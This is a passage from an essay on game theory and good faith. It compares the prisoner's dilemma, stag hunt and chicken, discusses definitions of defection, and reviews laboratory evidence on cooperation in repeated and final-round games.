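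Skyrms does the same conversion with slightly different payoffs and δ at 0.6, and finds that it gives an exact version of Hobbes's answer to the Foole. On this reading, the Foole reasons well but about the wrong game, because he ignores the future. Skyrms adds that this answer will persuade a Foole only if he believes that enough other people aren't Fooles. With Skyrms's numbers, the Foole would have to think the next person at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Repetition therefore replaces the original problem of cooperation with an easier one that still requires trust.

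Alican (2019), in *Fool Me Once, Shame On You, Fool Me Twice, Shame On Me*, gives a different reason for thinking that Hobbes does not describe a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that people whose lives are in danger will settle for an outcome that is good enough for everyone rather than hold out for the best one for themselves. That may be true of frightened people in general, but the Foole is by definition someone who would still like to cheat if he could do it safely.

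It is also hard to explain how people who all distrust one another could start to cooperate. In a town of hare hunters, each does best by hunting hare. Skyrms describes a few ways it could happen. Newcomers might use a signal to recognise one another and cooperate only with those who give it. They would do as well as the locals when they met locals, and better when they met each other. People might also copy successful strangers whom they can observe but don't deal with, or learn whom to deal with. Once cooperation has taken over, it would survive even if the signal stopped working, because nobody can gain by exploiting cooperators in a stag hunt, whereas they could in a prisoner's dilemma.

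### Agreeing on which way to cooperate

Abram Demski accepts most of this argument in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020). He thinks an apparent prisoner's dilemma is usually a stag hunt, because people deal with each other repeatedly, have reputations, sign contracts or know how the other person thinks. But he adds that there is usually more than one way to cooperate, and people disagree about which to choose.

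He illustrates this with two friends who want to meet at a pub. One gets 20 if they meet at the Xavier and 10 if they meet at the Yggdrasil, and the other's payoffs are reversed. If they go to different pubs, neither gets more than 2. Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium and is efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one friend without being worse for the other. The friends' interests hardly conflict, yet they could easily fail to meet.

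The same thing can happen to Anna and Ben, because the folk theorem allows them many equilibria. Suppose Anna thinks she deserves better terms because she went to the trouble of finding Ben. She proposes to post a book in two months out of three, while he posts one every month. She would average about 3.7 a month and he would average 2, still twice what he gets without trade. With δ at 0.75, her threat to stop trading is just enough to hold him to these terms. The reverse arrangement would be equally stable, and Ben would prefer it. But if each insists on their own terms and answers any departure from them with the grim trigger, they will soon get only 1 a month each.

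Each of them is offering to cooperate, but on terms the other won't accept. An outsider who saw only the results would mistake this for mutual cheating. Good faith doesn't require either of them to give in, because it applies to how people carry out an agreement, and they don't have one yet.

Demski suggests that people in this position should use milder threats than the grim trigger and accept changes that leave both of them better off. But he notes that someone who accepts every such change will accept some very poor deals. He concludes that most problems of collective action are really bargaining problems. Once people agree on a solution, a social norm or a government can usually enforce it.

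In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) argues that people solve the small bargaining problems of daily life so smoothly that they don't notice them. Examples include who goes through a door first, how long each person may speak and how much of a popular dish each person should take. He thinks the fairness norms behind these habits share a structure, which is roughly what people would agree to if they didn't know which position they would occupy. If Anna and Ben didn't know which of them they would be, they would probably choose the honest monthly swap, since it treats them alike and gives them the largest total.

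### Five textbook examples

One reader of Demski's essay tested the claim in its title on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma, and decided that the pub game was the better model for three of them. Climate negotiators meet year after year, and the wording of each agreement favours some countries over others, as a dispute about coal at the Glasgow talks showed. During the Cold War, the two sides could sign successive arms treaties and inspect each other's weapons, but had to bargain over which weapons to limit. Couples deal with each other constantly, and either partner can leave. The reader made an exception for abusive relationships, in which one partner can't or won't leave.

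Advertising turned out to be a real prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals with a fixed pool of customers would both save money if neither advertised, but each loses customers if only the other advertises, and the law generally forbids them to agree to stop. Doping in sport was less clear. An athlete tempted by a drug is in a prisoner's dilemma that the authorities have altered with tests and bans, while the people who negotiate the rules for those tests are in something like the pub game. The reader counted doping in Demski's favour, which made the score four out of five.

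That score seems generous. An athlete deciding whether to take a drug isn't negotiating, so three out of five would be fairer. Either score depends on one person's judgement of a few examples, though the analysis does show that one activity can contain several games.

In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) complain that writers often see a likeness between the dilemma and a real event, such as a price war between two petrol stations, and treat the likeness as an explanation without showing that the differences don't matter. They agree that a stag hunt would sometimes fit better, but they don't recommend the switch, because it would mean relying even more on a kind of model that they think has explained little. The "most" in Demski's title is an informed guess until someone studies many cases in detail.

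### Chicken and games with many players

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Anna would be in this game if her two lowest payoffs changed places, so she got 1 for posting alone and 0 if both kept their books. Ben was in this position when he lived somewhere remote and preferred being cheated to losing touch with her. If both of them felt that way, whoever first convinced the other that they would never post could keep both books. A person who refuses to cooperate in chicken exploits the other's fear of the worst outcome, but would give way if the other clearly wasn't going to.

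Most problems people compare to the prisoner's dilemma involve larger groups. Suppose ten collectors have 10 units of money each and could pay for a shared catalogue. Every unit they contribute produces 3 units of benefit, which all ten share equally. A collector who gives 10 gets back only 3, so each does better by giving nothing. Yet each ends up with 30 if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. Economists call this a public goods game, and it is the group game closest to the prisoner's dilemma.

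If nine contribute and one doesn't, the nine have 27 each and the free rider has 37. The free rider has taken advantage of the others, but they are still far better off than they would be without a catalogue. But if Ben posts his book and Anna keeps hers, he gets 0, when he would have had 1 if they had never dealt with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit calls conduct like Anna's foul dealing. His example is a person who keeps their weapons after everyone else has disarmed. The two-player prisoner's dilemma always involves foul dealing, because S is lower than P. Someone who pictures every social problem as a two-player dilemma may therefore mistake free riding for betrayal.

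The tragedy of the commons also differs from the prisoner's dilemma. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Each herder gains the full value of grazing another cow but bears only a small part of the damage, so together they ruin the land. Grazing counts as defecting, but if nobody grazed, the pasture would be wasted. The herders' total benefit is highest when some graze and others hold back. While there is room, a herder who defects harms nobody, and the difficulty is deciding fairly who may graze.

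In other cases the group needs a fixed number of people to help. Suppose that 25 people support a proposal that will pass if 13 of them vote. If exactly 13 vote, none of them would gain by staying home, because the proposal would then fail, and a fourteenth vote would change nothing. The 12 who stay home may be shirking, but they don't make the others worse off. The proposal can fail when nobody knows how many will vote. Each supporter may reason that either too few others will vote or enough will vote without them, and then nobody votes.

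Some group projects can succeed only if everyone cooperates, as when a single leak would ruin a secret investigation. These are stag hunts with many players. Hume wrote that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they shared, but that a thousand could not. With the payoffs from the deer hunt, a hunter with one companion needs to think that person at least 75 per cent likely to stay at their post. With nine companions who decide independently, the hunter needs to think each of them at least about 97 per cent likely to stay. Someone who stays out of such a project may want it to succeed but doubt that it will.

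### What makes an act a defection

Turner (2020), in *What counts as defection?*, offers a definition meant to cover all of these games. It starts from a set of strategies, s, which might be what the players are doing or what they have agreed to do. It also gives each player's payoff a weight, w, of zero or more, to reflect how much that player counts. Player i defects by switching to an act a if two things are true:

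uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(s)

Σⱼ wⱼuⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ wⱼuⱼ(s)

Here u is a player's payoff, and s₋ᵢ is what everyone except i does. The first line requires the switch to benefit the person who makes it, and the second requires it to lower the group's weighted total. If Anna and Ben count equally and both were going to post, Anna defects by keeping her book, because she gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5. Whether a switch is a defection can depend on the weights, and so on whose welfare counts.

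Turner proves that nobody can defect against a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by departing from one alone. Turner also proves that defection is impossible when all the players have the same payoffs and, with equal weights, when one player's gain is always another's loss. In a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken, however, Turner proves that there is always some set of strategies against which a player can defect.

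The result for the stag hunt is the surprising one, because a player who is sure that the other will hunt deer gains nothing by chasing hares. Defection is possible only when the player is unsure. In Skyrms's deer hunt, suppose that the other hunter will go for the deer with probability x. Switching from deer to hare brings you 3 instead of 4x on average, so you gain if x is below 3/4. The switch lowers the expected total for the two of you if x is above 3/8, because you may spoil a hunt that would have worked. Hunting hare is therefore a defection under Turner's definition when x is between 3/8 and 3/4. Below 3/8, the switch is better for the pair as well as for you.

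A well-known essay on the online forum LessWrong, *The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"*, takes a more forgiving view. It borrows an example from Duncan Sabien in which five hunters can each spend 5 points to catch a stag worth 50, or 1 point to catch a rabbit worth 3, and share whatever they catch. If all five go for the stag, each gains 5. If one quietly goes for a rabbit, the stag escapes, the other four lose 4.4 each, and the rabbit hunter loses 0.4. A stag hunter who started with only 5 points would be left with 0.6, and so has good reason to be wary of other people's stag hunts.

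The essay's author used to see people who wouldn't join worthwhile projects as defectors, but came to think this was usually a mistake. Someone who promises to pay the rent on time and then doesn't has defected, but someone who says your big project isn't important and gets on with their own work has taken nothing from you. One commenter objected that if "defect" has the wrong overtones, we should change the word and not the game, since defection can be good for society and cooperation can be harmful.

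In another comment on the essay, Turner traced many quarrels about defection to differences in what people believed. If you thought everyone had agreed to hunt the stag and I thought hardly anyone had, you will see my decision not to join as a breach, and I will see it as a sensible precaution. This partly reconciles the two views, but good faith also depends on what each person said and who relied on it. A hunter who nodded vaguely at the plan has broken no promise, though it would have been decent to speak up before the others set out. A hunter who firmly promised to join and then panicked has let the others down, even if the panic left everyone worse off, including the hunter.

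Turner's definition of defection was not designed to describe good faith, and defecting in his sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for breaking faith. Suppose that Anna and Ben are both using the grim trigger with δ at 0.75, and Ben starts keeping his books out of spite. He breaks faith with her, but he isn't defecting in Turner's sense, because his own total falls from 12 to 8. Now suppose that in a single swap Anna plans to post her book and Ben plans to keep his. If she finds out and keeps hers too, her payoff rises from 0 to 1 and their combined payoff falls from 5 to 2. With equal weights that is a defection, though she has only refused to let him cheat her.

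### Whether the dilemma is a good model of morality

Binmore thinks that Gauthier, like a whole generation of scholars, was mistaken to put the prisoner's dilemma at the centre of moral philosophy. In his view the dilemma is about as unfavourable to cooperation as a game could be, so people would never have evolved as social animals if it were typical of human life. He finds the failure of rational players to cooperate in it no more paradoxical than the drowning of a strong swimmer whose feet are set in concrete.

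Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, recalls that his mother used to respond to bad behaviour by asking, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" As a boy, he would silently reply that he wasn't everybody. He still thinks this reply is right in a prisoner's dilemma, where one person's conduct doesn't change anyone else's. But he grants that what everyone else is actually doing can be a very good reason to do the same, as when two rowers have one oar each.

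Steven Kuhn, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma, has found a different difficulty. Moral philosophers who use the game tend to assume that players should aim for mutual cooperation, but in some prisoner's dilemmas both players can expect more from something else. Suppose the pair of books were worth 7 to each collector instead of 5. If Anna and Ben both post, they get 3 each. If they toss a coin and the loser gives up their book, each can expect 3.5. Even if they randomise separately, each posting with a probability of 5/6, they can expect slightly more than 3. Kuhn calls a dilemma "pure" if the players can't improve on mutual cooperation by randomising separately. The original book swap is pure, but a moral rule of always making the cooperative move would be bad advice in a dilemma that isn't.

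Gauthier's defenders can answer Binmore that moral rules matter most when cooperation doesn't pay, however rare those cases are. Binmore thinks this attention to hard cases misleads philosophers. He compares moral rules to the instincts of a young jackdaw that went through all the motions of bathing on a marble-topped table. We can learn a good deal about the bird's instincts from this, but it would be a mistake to think that bathing on tables does jackdaws any good. On this view, if Anna posts a book to a stranger she will never deal with again, she is following a rule that suits her ordinary dealings. That may well explain where her honesty came from, but if Ben's book had already arrived, she would still need to know whether to be honest this time.

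### Where the dilemma remains

Demski's argument fails where none of his reasons for expecting a stag hunt are present, as in the original single swap between strangers. Repeated dealings are also still dilemmas when δ is below 1/2, because keeping every book is then the better plan even against the grim trigger, so it is dominant again.

A long relationship can also contain individual acts with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. For example, Anna and Ben would each gain by sending a fake book that the other could never detect, yet both would rather exchange real books than fakes.

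Skyrms argues that when members of a large population meet at random to play a true prisoner's dilemma, defectors are bound to do better than cooperators, because both meet the same mix of people. Anyone who explains how cooperation survives in a large population must therefore either show that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance or admit that the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

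Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, expects people in a true prisoner's dilemma to follow a norm suited to repeated dealings at first, then give it up as they learn that nobody can punish them. If he is right, good faith between strangers is a habit carried over from other games and will fade with experience.

### Questions that tell the games apart

Two questions about payoffs are enough to distinguish the main two-player games, as long as both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

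| If the other cooperates, would you gain by not cooperating? (Is T above R?) | If the other doesn't cooperate, would you lose by cooperating? (Is P above S?) | Game | Usual reason for not cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | It pays whatever the other does |
| No | Yes | Stag hunt | Doubt that the other will cooperate |
| Yes | No | Chicken | Hope that the other will give way |
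| No | No | Prisoner's delight | A mistake, or spite |

The answers depend on how many of the swaps the payoffs cover. If Anna considers only this month's swap, she answers yes to both questions. If she considers the whole series, with δ at 0.75 and Ben using the grim trigger, she answers no to the first.

Two people in the same dealing can also answer differently. The isolated Ben would answer no to the second question, while Anna would answer yes.

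## How often people cooperate when repetition makes it pay

In theory, Anna has good reason to post her book every month if another swap is 75 per cent likely and Ben is using the grim trigger. Economists have had thousands of people play games like hers for small sums of money to see how many actually cooperate.

### Bringing an open-ended game into the laboratory

An experiment has to end, but cooperation should unravel if players know which round is the last. In 1978, Alvin Roth and J. Keith Murnighan avoided this problem by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the same two players would meet again. The experimenter sets the probability of continuing, δ, and tells the players what it is, but they don't know while playing a round whether it is the last.

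People seem to understand the random stopping rule. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants estimated how many rounds to expect. Their guesses averaged 1.96 when the right answer was 2, and 3.81 when it was 4. In a direct comparison, people also cooperated more under random stopping than in games with a fixed number of rounds and the same average length, though they may have expected a last round sooner or later because no experiment can go on for ever.

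In an early experiment by Roth and Murnighan, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. But participants had little chance to learn, because they played just one repeated game in each condition. They also played against a programmed opponent, and only the best player won a prize. Later researchers had people play many repeated games, or matches, with a new partner in most of them, and paid them according to what they earned.

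### Half of them start by defecting

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, most of them from this later work. The data cover 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. To compare games with different payoffs, they described each one by the continuation probability δ, the temptation g and the loss ℓ from cooperating with a defector. They focused mostly on the first round of each match, since later choices depend partly on what the partner has done.

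In the first round of the seventh match, 14 per cent of people cooperated in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium (δ below g/(1 + g)), some of which lasted only a single round. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, 49 per cent did. So meeting the condition for the grim trigger makes a large difference, but about half of the people who could have sustained cooperation still began by defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that this counts against the common assumption in economics that people will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

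About 73 per cent of the participants came from experiments that at least one of the pair had helped to run, but the main results were the same without them.

The averages also hide big differences between games. In one experiment, δ was 0.75 and g was 1, as in the monthly book swap, so honest dealing could have been an equilibrium. But ℓ was 8, as if Anna would lose 16 by posting her book to a cheat, instead of the 1 she would lose in the original swap. By the seventh match, hardly anyone cooperated. The equilibrium condition can't explain this, because it doesn't include ℓ.

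### How much doubt cooperation can survive

The loss matters because Anna doesn't know whether Ben will use the grim trigger or keep every book. Count each payoff from P upwards, in units of R − P, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 a month and mutual defection 0. If Anna uses the grim trigger, she can expect 1/(1 − δ) in total from a cooperative Ben and −ℓ from a cheat. If she keeps every book, she gets 1 + g from a cooperative Ben and nothing from a cheat. At even odds, the grim trigger is at least as good when

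1/(1 − δ) − ℓ ≥ 1 + g, or δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

Above this threshold, cooperation is risk-dominant. For the book swap the threshold is again 0.6, but when ℓ is 8 it rises to 0.9.

A finer measure is the lowest chance of a cooperative partner at which it is worth cooperating. If cooperation can be an equilibrium at all, this is

(1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)).

When δ is 0.75, the formula gives 20 per cent for the book swap, as worked out earlier, and 80 per cent for the version where ℓ is 8. Economists call this number the size of the "basin of attraction" of always defecting, because it is the share of possible beliefs about the partner that make defecting the better plan. The smaller it is, the more a player can doubt the partner and still find cooperating the better plan.

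| Percentage cooperating in the first round | Match 1 | Match 7 | Match 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Risk dominance separates the games somewhat better than the equilibrium condition does. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium but wasn't risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in a single round. (Fewer than half of the participants played a fifteenth match, so the last column describes a smaller set of experiments.)

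Even when cooperation is risk-dominant, rates are high only if it is worth cooperating with a partner who is very unlikely to do the same. In two games with a continuation probability of 7/8, cooperation was risk-dominant, but the rates differed widely. In one, g and ℓ were both 1/3, so cooperating was worthwhile for anyone who thought their partner at least 5 per cent likely to cooperate, and 86 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of the seventh match. In the other, g was 1/2 and ℓ was 3.5, which raised that threshold to 35 per cent, and only about a third of people cooperated.

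### What people learn from playing

For *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 matches each. Players earned 50 points for defecting alone, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating alone. Mutual cooperation earned them 32, 40 or 48 points, and the probability of another round, δ, was either 1/2 or 3/4.

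| δ | Reward (R) | Lowest chance of a cooperative partner at which cooperating pays | First-round cooperation over all matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | It never pays | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% |

People cooperated more when they needed less confidence in a partner, with one small exception (the 72 and 81 per cent rows reverse the pattern).

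These differences mostly developed with practice. Where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent in the opening matches to 5.5 per cent after more than a hundred rounds. Where it could be an equilibrium but wasn't risk-dominant, it fell from 31 to 22 per cent. Where it was risk-dominant, it rose from 47 to 71 per cent, although it ended lower than it began in three of those nine sessions.

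The pooled data show the same thing. With the book swap's payoffs and δ at 0.9, estimated first-round cooperation rises from about 58 per cent in the first match to 75 per cent in the fifteenth. For a single swap, it falls from 43 to 10 per cent. A researcher who looked only at first matches would conclude that repetition hardly matters, which is roughly what the early experiments seemed to show.

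People apparently learn about each other as well as about the game. If someone's last partner opened by cooperating, they were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next match by cooperating, usually with a different partner. They were also 6 points more likely to do so after a 15-round match than after a 5-round match, even though the odds of continuing were the same. So if people start out with roughly the level of trust that makes cooperation worthwhile, luck could lead two groups playing the same game to cooperate at very different rates.

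### Playing against a known grim trigger

If doubt about partners were the only obstacle, people should play almost perfectly once it is removed. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) tested this in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having people play against a computer. They told participants that it used the grim trigger and explained exactly what that meant. The temptation g was 1, so the best plan was to cooperate in every round when δ was above 1/2 and defect in every round when it was below.

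Only 1 to 3 per cent of participants did this throughout. When δ was 0.7, about three-quarters cooperated in the first round, so about a quarter gave up money even though they knew how the computer would play. Between 40 and 54 per cent, depending on the group, cooperated at least once after defecting, when the computer was certain to defect for the rest of the match. Others began by cooperating, then defected in a round they seem to have guessed would be the last. This became more common with experience, although the chance of the match ending was the same after every round.

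Doubt about what a partner will do still explains part of the shortfall in ordinary experiments, since people's first moves responded much more strongly to δ against the computer than they do against human partners. But when another round was only 10 per cent likely, between 10 and 26 per cent of people still cooperated in the first round, even though they were playing a computer and had no one's trust to betray. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people give limited attention to the details of the game and fall back on what usually works for them elsewhere. If so, some of the cooperation between human players that looks like kindness is probably habit or confusion.

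### The strategies people use

It is hard to tell what strategy someone is using. If Anna and Ben cooperate throughout, either might be using the grim trigger, tit for tat, or a strategy that never retaliates. Researchers usually list possible strategies, allow for occasional mistakes, and estimate what share of people using each one would best explain the observed choices. The estimates depend on the list, because if it leaves out a popular strategy, people who use that strategy will be counted as using similar ones.

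In 15 of the 17 games for which Dal Bó and Fréchette give estimates, most participants used one of three simple strategies: always defecting, the grim trigger or tit for tat. The mix depends on the payoffs. In an experiment that asked people for their plans, with δ at 3/4, 47 per cent planned always to defect when the temptation to defect was large. When it was very small, only 12 per cent did, while 35 per cent chose the grim trigger and 30 per cent tit for tat. Few people cooperate unconditionally in any of these games.

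*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) extended the evidence to longer games, with δ at 0.9 and 0.95 and rewards that nobody had tried at those lengths. The human participants again used strategies from the tit-for-tat and grim-trigger families.

The popularity of tit for tat is a little awkward for the theory of repeated dealing, because a self-interested player generally wouldn't carry out its threats. People also hardly ever use win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that many simulations of evolution favour. In *Direct reciprocity among humans*, Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) compared the theory with the experiments and found that it predicts fairly well when people will cooperate, but not which strategies they will use in games with no known end. Rossetti and Hilbe think win-stay, lose-shift may seem strange to people because, after one player has cheated, it returns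 to cooperation only once both have defected.

### When moves can go wrong

In most of these experiments, players see what their partner chose. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had the computer reverse one move in eight at random. Players knew the error rate and when their own move had been reversed, but couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Anna would be in this position if Ben's book didn't arrive and she knew the post lost one parcel in eight.

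People were much more patient when the games included errors. In games that favoured cooperation, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 63 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Many later described this as giving the other person the benefit of the doubt. About 65 per cent used strategies that took into account more than the previous round, compared with 28 per cent without errors. Versions of tit for tat and the grim trigger that wait for two or three defections before retaliating were common, and in the games that favoured cooperation, the successful strategies were patient.

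People tolerate some errors, but frequent errors can reduce cooperation. In the game with the largest gains from cooperation, people cooperated in 78 per cent of all rounds when there were no errors, 82 per cent when one move in sixteen went wrong and 59 per cent when one in eight did. Rossetti and Hilbe cite several studies in which even a little noise reduced cooperation. Evans and Sesmero, in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that people also cooperated less when their payoffs varied at random, apparently because they misjudged what their partners had done. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, report that a significant share of people follow generous tit for tat when each player gets only a private, unreliable signal of the other's move.

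### The dispute over Payback

Fudenberg and colleagues also found that risk dominance predicted cooperation poorly once errors were possible. In their games, a player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8. First-round cooperation was 54 per cent when the benefit to the partner was 3 and 75 per cent when it was 4, and was barely higher at 5 or 8. But tit for tat becomes risk-dominant only when the benefit reaches 5.

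In *It's Payback Time* (2022), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues think this result came from leaving a strategy off the list. Suppose Ben's book gets lost in April. Under the strategy they call Payback, Anna keeps her book in May while Ben posts his, and in June both post again. Ben treats May as repayment and doesn't retaliate, so they avoid the feud that tit for tat would start. Payback resembles Sugden's strategies of atonement, and it limits the damage from mistakes much better than tit for tat or the grim trigger. With a benefit of 8 and one move in eight going wrong, two Payback players can expect 38.8 points each over a match, compared with 30.6 if both use tit for tat and 19.6 if both use the grim trigger.

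Payback becomes risk-dominant when the benefit rises from 3 to 4, which is also where cooperation jumped. At a benefit of 3, using Payback is justified only if the chance that the partner also uses it is at least 81 per cent. At 4, the threshold is 40 per cent. Bigoni and colleagues then re-estimated the strategy shares with Payback included. Tit for tat's share fell to zero in four of the six games, while Payback's was between 7 and 17 per cent.

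They make a good case that risk dominance still matters when mistakes happen, but a weaker one that people use Payback. When they replaced tit for tat with Payback on a shorter list of strategies, the list fitted the choices about as well as before, so the data don't clearly distinguish the two strategies. They also proposed Payback after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on new results.

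Fudenberg and colleagues treated always defecting as the only equilibrium in the game with a benefit of 3, but by Bigoni and colleagues' calculation, Payback is also an equilibrium. If that is right, this game is another case in which people mostly failed to reach a cooperative equilibrium that was available. Its low cooperation rate then doesn't show that people need such an equilibrium before they will cooperate.

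### What the experiments imply for the four positions

The claim that repeated dealing makes good faith advantageous is accurate about what cooperation requires, since experienced players rarely cooperate in games where cooperation can't be an equilibrium. But it is a poor basis for predicting that self-interested people will cooperate whenever they could gain by it.

Treating repeated dilemmas as stag hunts, as Demski and Skyrms do, can explain much of the gap, since people cooperate more when cooperation requires less confidence in the other player. But people usually settle on cooperation in ordinary laboratory stag hunts when it is both risk-dominant and best for everyone, and they often don't in repeated dilemmas that meet the same conditions. They also make plenty of mistakes even when they have no reason to doubt the other player. People seem to find repeated dilemmas harder than a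 two-by-two table of plans would suggest.

These experiments are a poor test of Gauthier's theory, because strangers at computer terminals have almost no way to read each other's dispositions. Under those conditions he too would expect a rational person to defect when cooperation can't be an equilibrium.

Bicchieri's account of norms fits the finding that people cooperate more after meeting a cooperator, since a norm follower needs to believe that others will do their part. But a selfish player would also come to expect more cooperation, so the finding doesn't distinguish norm followers from selfish players. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at people's motives and at what they do when they know a round is the last.

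### Small stakes and no promises

Most of the participants were students playing for small sums. In the New York experiment they earned about $26 on average for the whole session. When the reward was 40 points, defecting on a cooperative partner gained a student 10 points, or 6 cents. Such small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Some people who would never cheat a friend may defect because they see 6 cents as part of a game, and some who cooperate might defect if they stood to gain $60,000. Duffy and colleagues' online workers were more representative of the public than students are, and they played no better, but that is little evidence of how people would act with larger sums.

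A more serious limitation for the study of good faith is that the players have usually made no agreement. Fudenberg and colleagues labelled the moves A and B, and a student who chose B cost a stranger some money but broke no promise, whereas Anna or Ben would break an agreement by defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an exception in which pairs could make a non-binding agreement in advance about what both would play. How people play in their first match usually helps to predict how they play later in the session, but in that experiment it no longer did once the researchers accounted for whether a pair had agreed to cooperate.

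With only two moves, players also have little opportunity for the subtler kinds of bad faith. They can't send a book with ten pages missing, stay silent about a repaired binding or rely on a badly worded clause. In the games without errors, partners see every defection at once. Self-interest should do most to keep people honest under these conditions, yet many people still fail to cooperate.

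## What people do when no future gain is at stake

We can test whether Anna is keeping faith with Ben or just protecting her supply of books by seeing what she does when she knows there will be no more swaps. In experiments without promises, most people who cooperate while it might benefit them stop when it no longer can. People cooperate a good deal more when they have given their word.

### The last round of a game of known length

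Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had New York students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas of four or eight rounds and told them the length in advance. Each student played 20 or 30 matches, with a new random partner each time. In the first 15 matches, 8 per cent of the students cooperated in the last round, and under 4 per cent did so in later matches.

In the eight-round game with the smaller temptation, first-round cooperation rose with practice from 80 to 88 per cent, while last-round cooperation fell from 9 to 3 per cent. Most students had settled on cooperating up to a certain round and then defecting for good. The round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten matches, so the students were learning backward induction by trial and error, but very slowly. When Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer sessions of this game, first-round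 cooperation stayed above 80 per cent long after any real session would have ended.

These students cooperated for several rounds and then tried to be the first to cheat, so it would be odd to credit them with good faith. But the last-round figures don't prove that hardly any of them would have cooperated with an honest partner. Because both players moved at the same time, a student who expected to be cheated had reason to defect, even if they would happily have repaid a cooperator. Bicchieri's norm followers, who cooperate on condition that others do, would also have defected if they expected to be cheated.

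### Repaying a partner who has already cooperated

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, removed this doubt by having one player move first. They recruited 180 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and gave each a fixed partner. After every round there was a 60 per cent chance of another. In the main version, players didn't know whether the current round was the final one, so they submitted one choice in case it was and another in case it wasn't. Second movers also chose separately for a partner who had cooperated and a partner who had defected. A second mover whose partner has cooperated in the final round is in the same position as Anna once Ben's book has arrived.

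| Second mover's plan | If play continues | If this is the last round | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copy the first mover | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | Under 5% |
| Other | Various | Various | 13% |

A third of the second movers' plans were to return cooperation only if more play was to follow. These plans produced 57 per cent of the second movers' cooperative choices, compared with 14 per cent for strong reciprocity. First movers seem to have expected this, because their most common plan was also to cooperate only if play continued.

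The 6 per cent figure for strong reciprocity understates how trustworthy people were, though, because some second movers with other plans also repaid a cooperator in the last round. In all, 21 per cent did so, compared with 48 per cent when play went on. This version had only 30 second movers, so 21 per cent is about six people.

*Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (Reuben and Suetens, 2018) reports a later experiment in which building a reputation could not raise a player's expected points. Students at Northwestern University played one round, and a coin toss decided whether the same pair would play a second and final one. In one version, a second mover who cheated a cooperator in the first round gained 13 points for certain. Returning the cooperation could bring at most an even chance of 25 extra points in the second round, worth 12.5 on average. A selfish student should therefore have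 cheated at once, whatever they believed about their partner. Yet even after plenty of practice, 19 per cent of second movers' plans were to return cooperation in the first round and defect in the second. When the immediate gain from cheating was 20 points, the share of such plans was only 6 per cent.

Some people who stop cooperating when they won't meet again may have been following a habit of treating people well while they might, without calculating that cooperation benefited them. The habit responds to how much they must give up to cooperate, but it isn't the careful self-interest described in the theory of repeated games.

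Another 14 per cent of experienced players' plans were to repay cooperation in both rounds, and this share was the same whether cheating gained 13 points or 20. People acting in good faith should behave this way, at least when the temptation to cheat varies only a little.

The experiment also roughly tests Binmore's prediction that people will stop following norms as they learn that nobody can punish them. In the version with the larger gains from cooperation, first movers' cooperation fell from 26 per cent in their first game to 9 per cent in the last five of 15 further games. But the share of second movers willing to repay a cooperator in the final round was 19 per cent at both the start and the end of the experiment. In the other version, that share fell from 23 to 19 per cent. Students apparently learned not to trust strangers, but few of the trustworthy ones learned to cheat. Binmore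 could say that the rest would have learned eventually, and an hour in a laboratory may be too short to settle the matter.

### Whether generous people cooperate more

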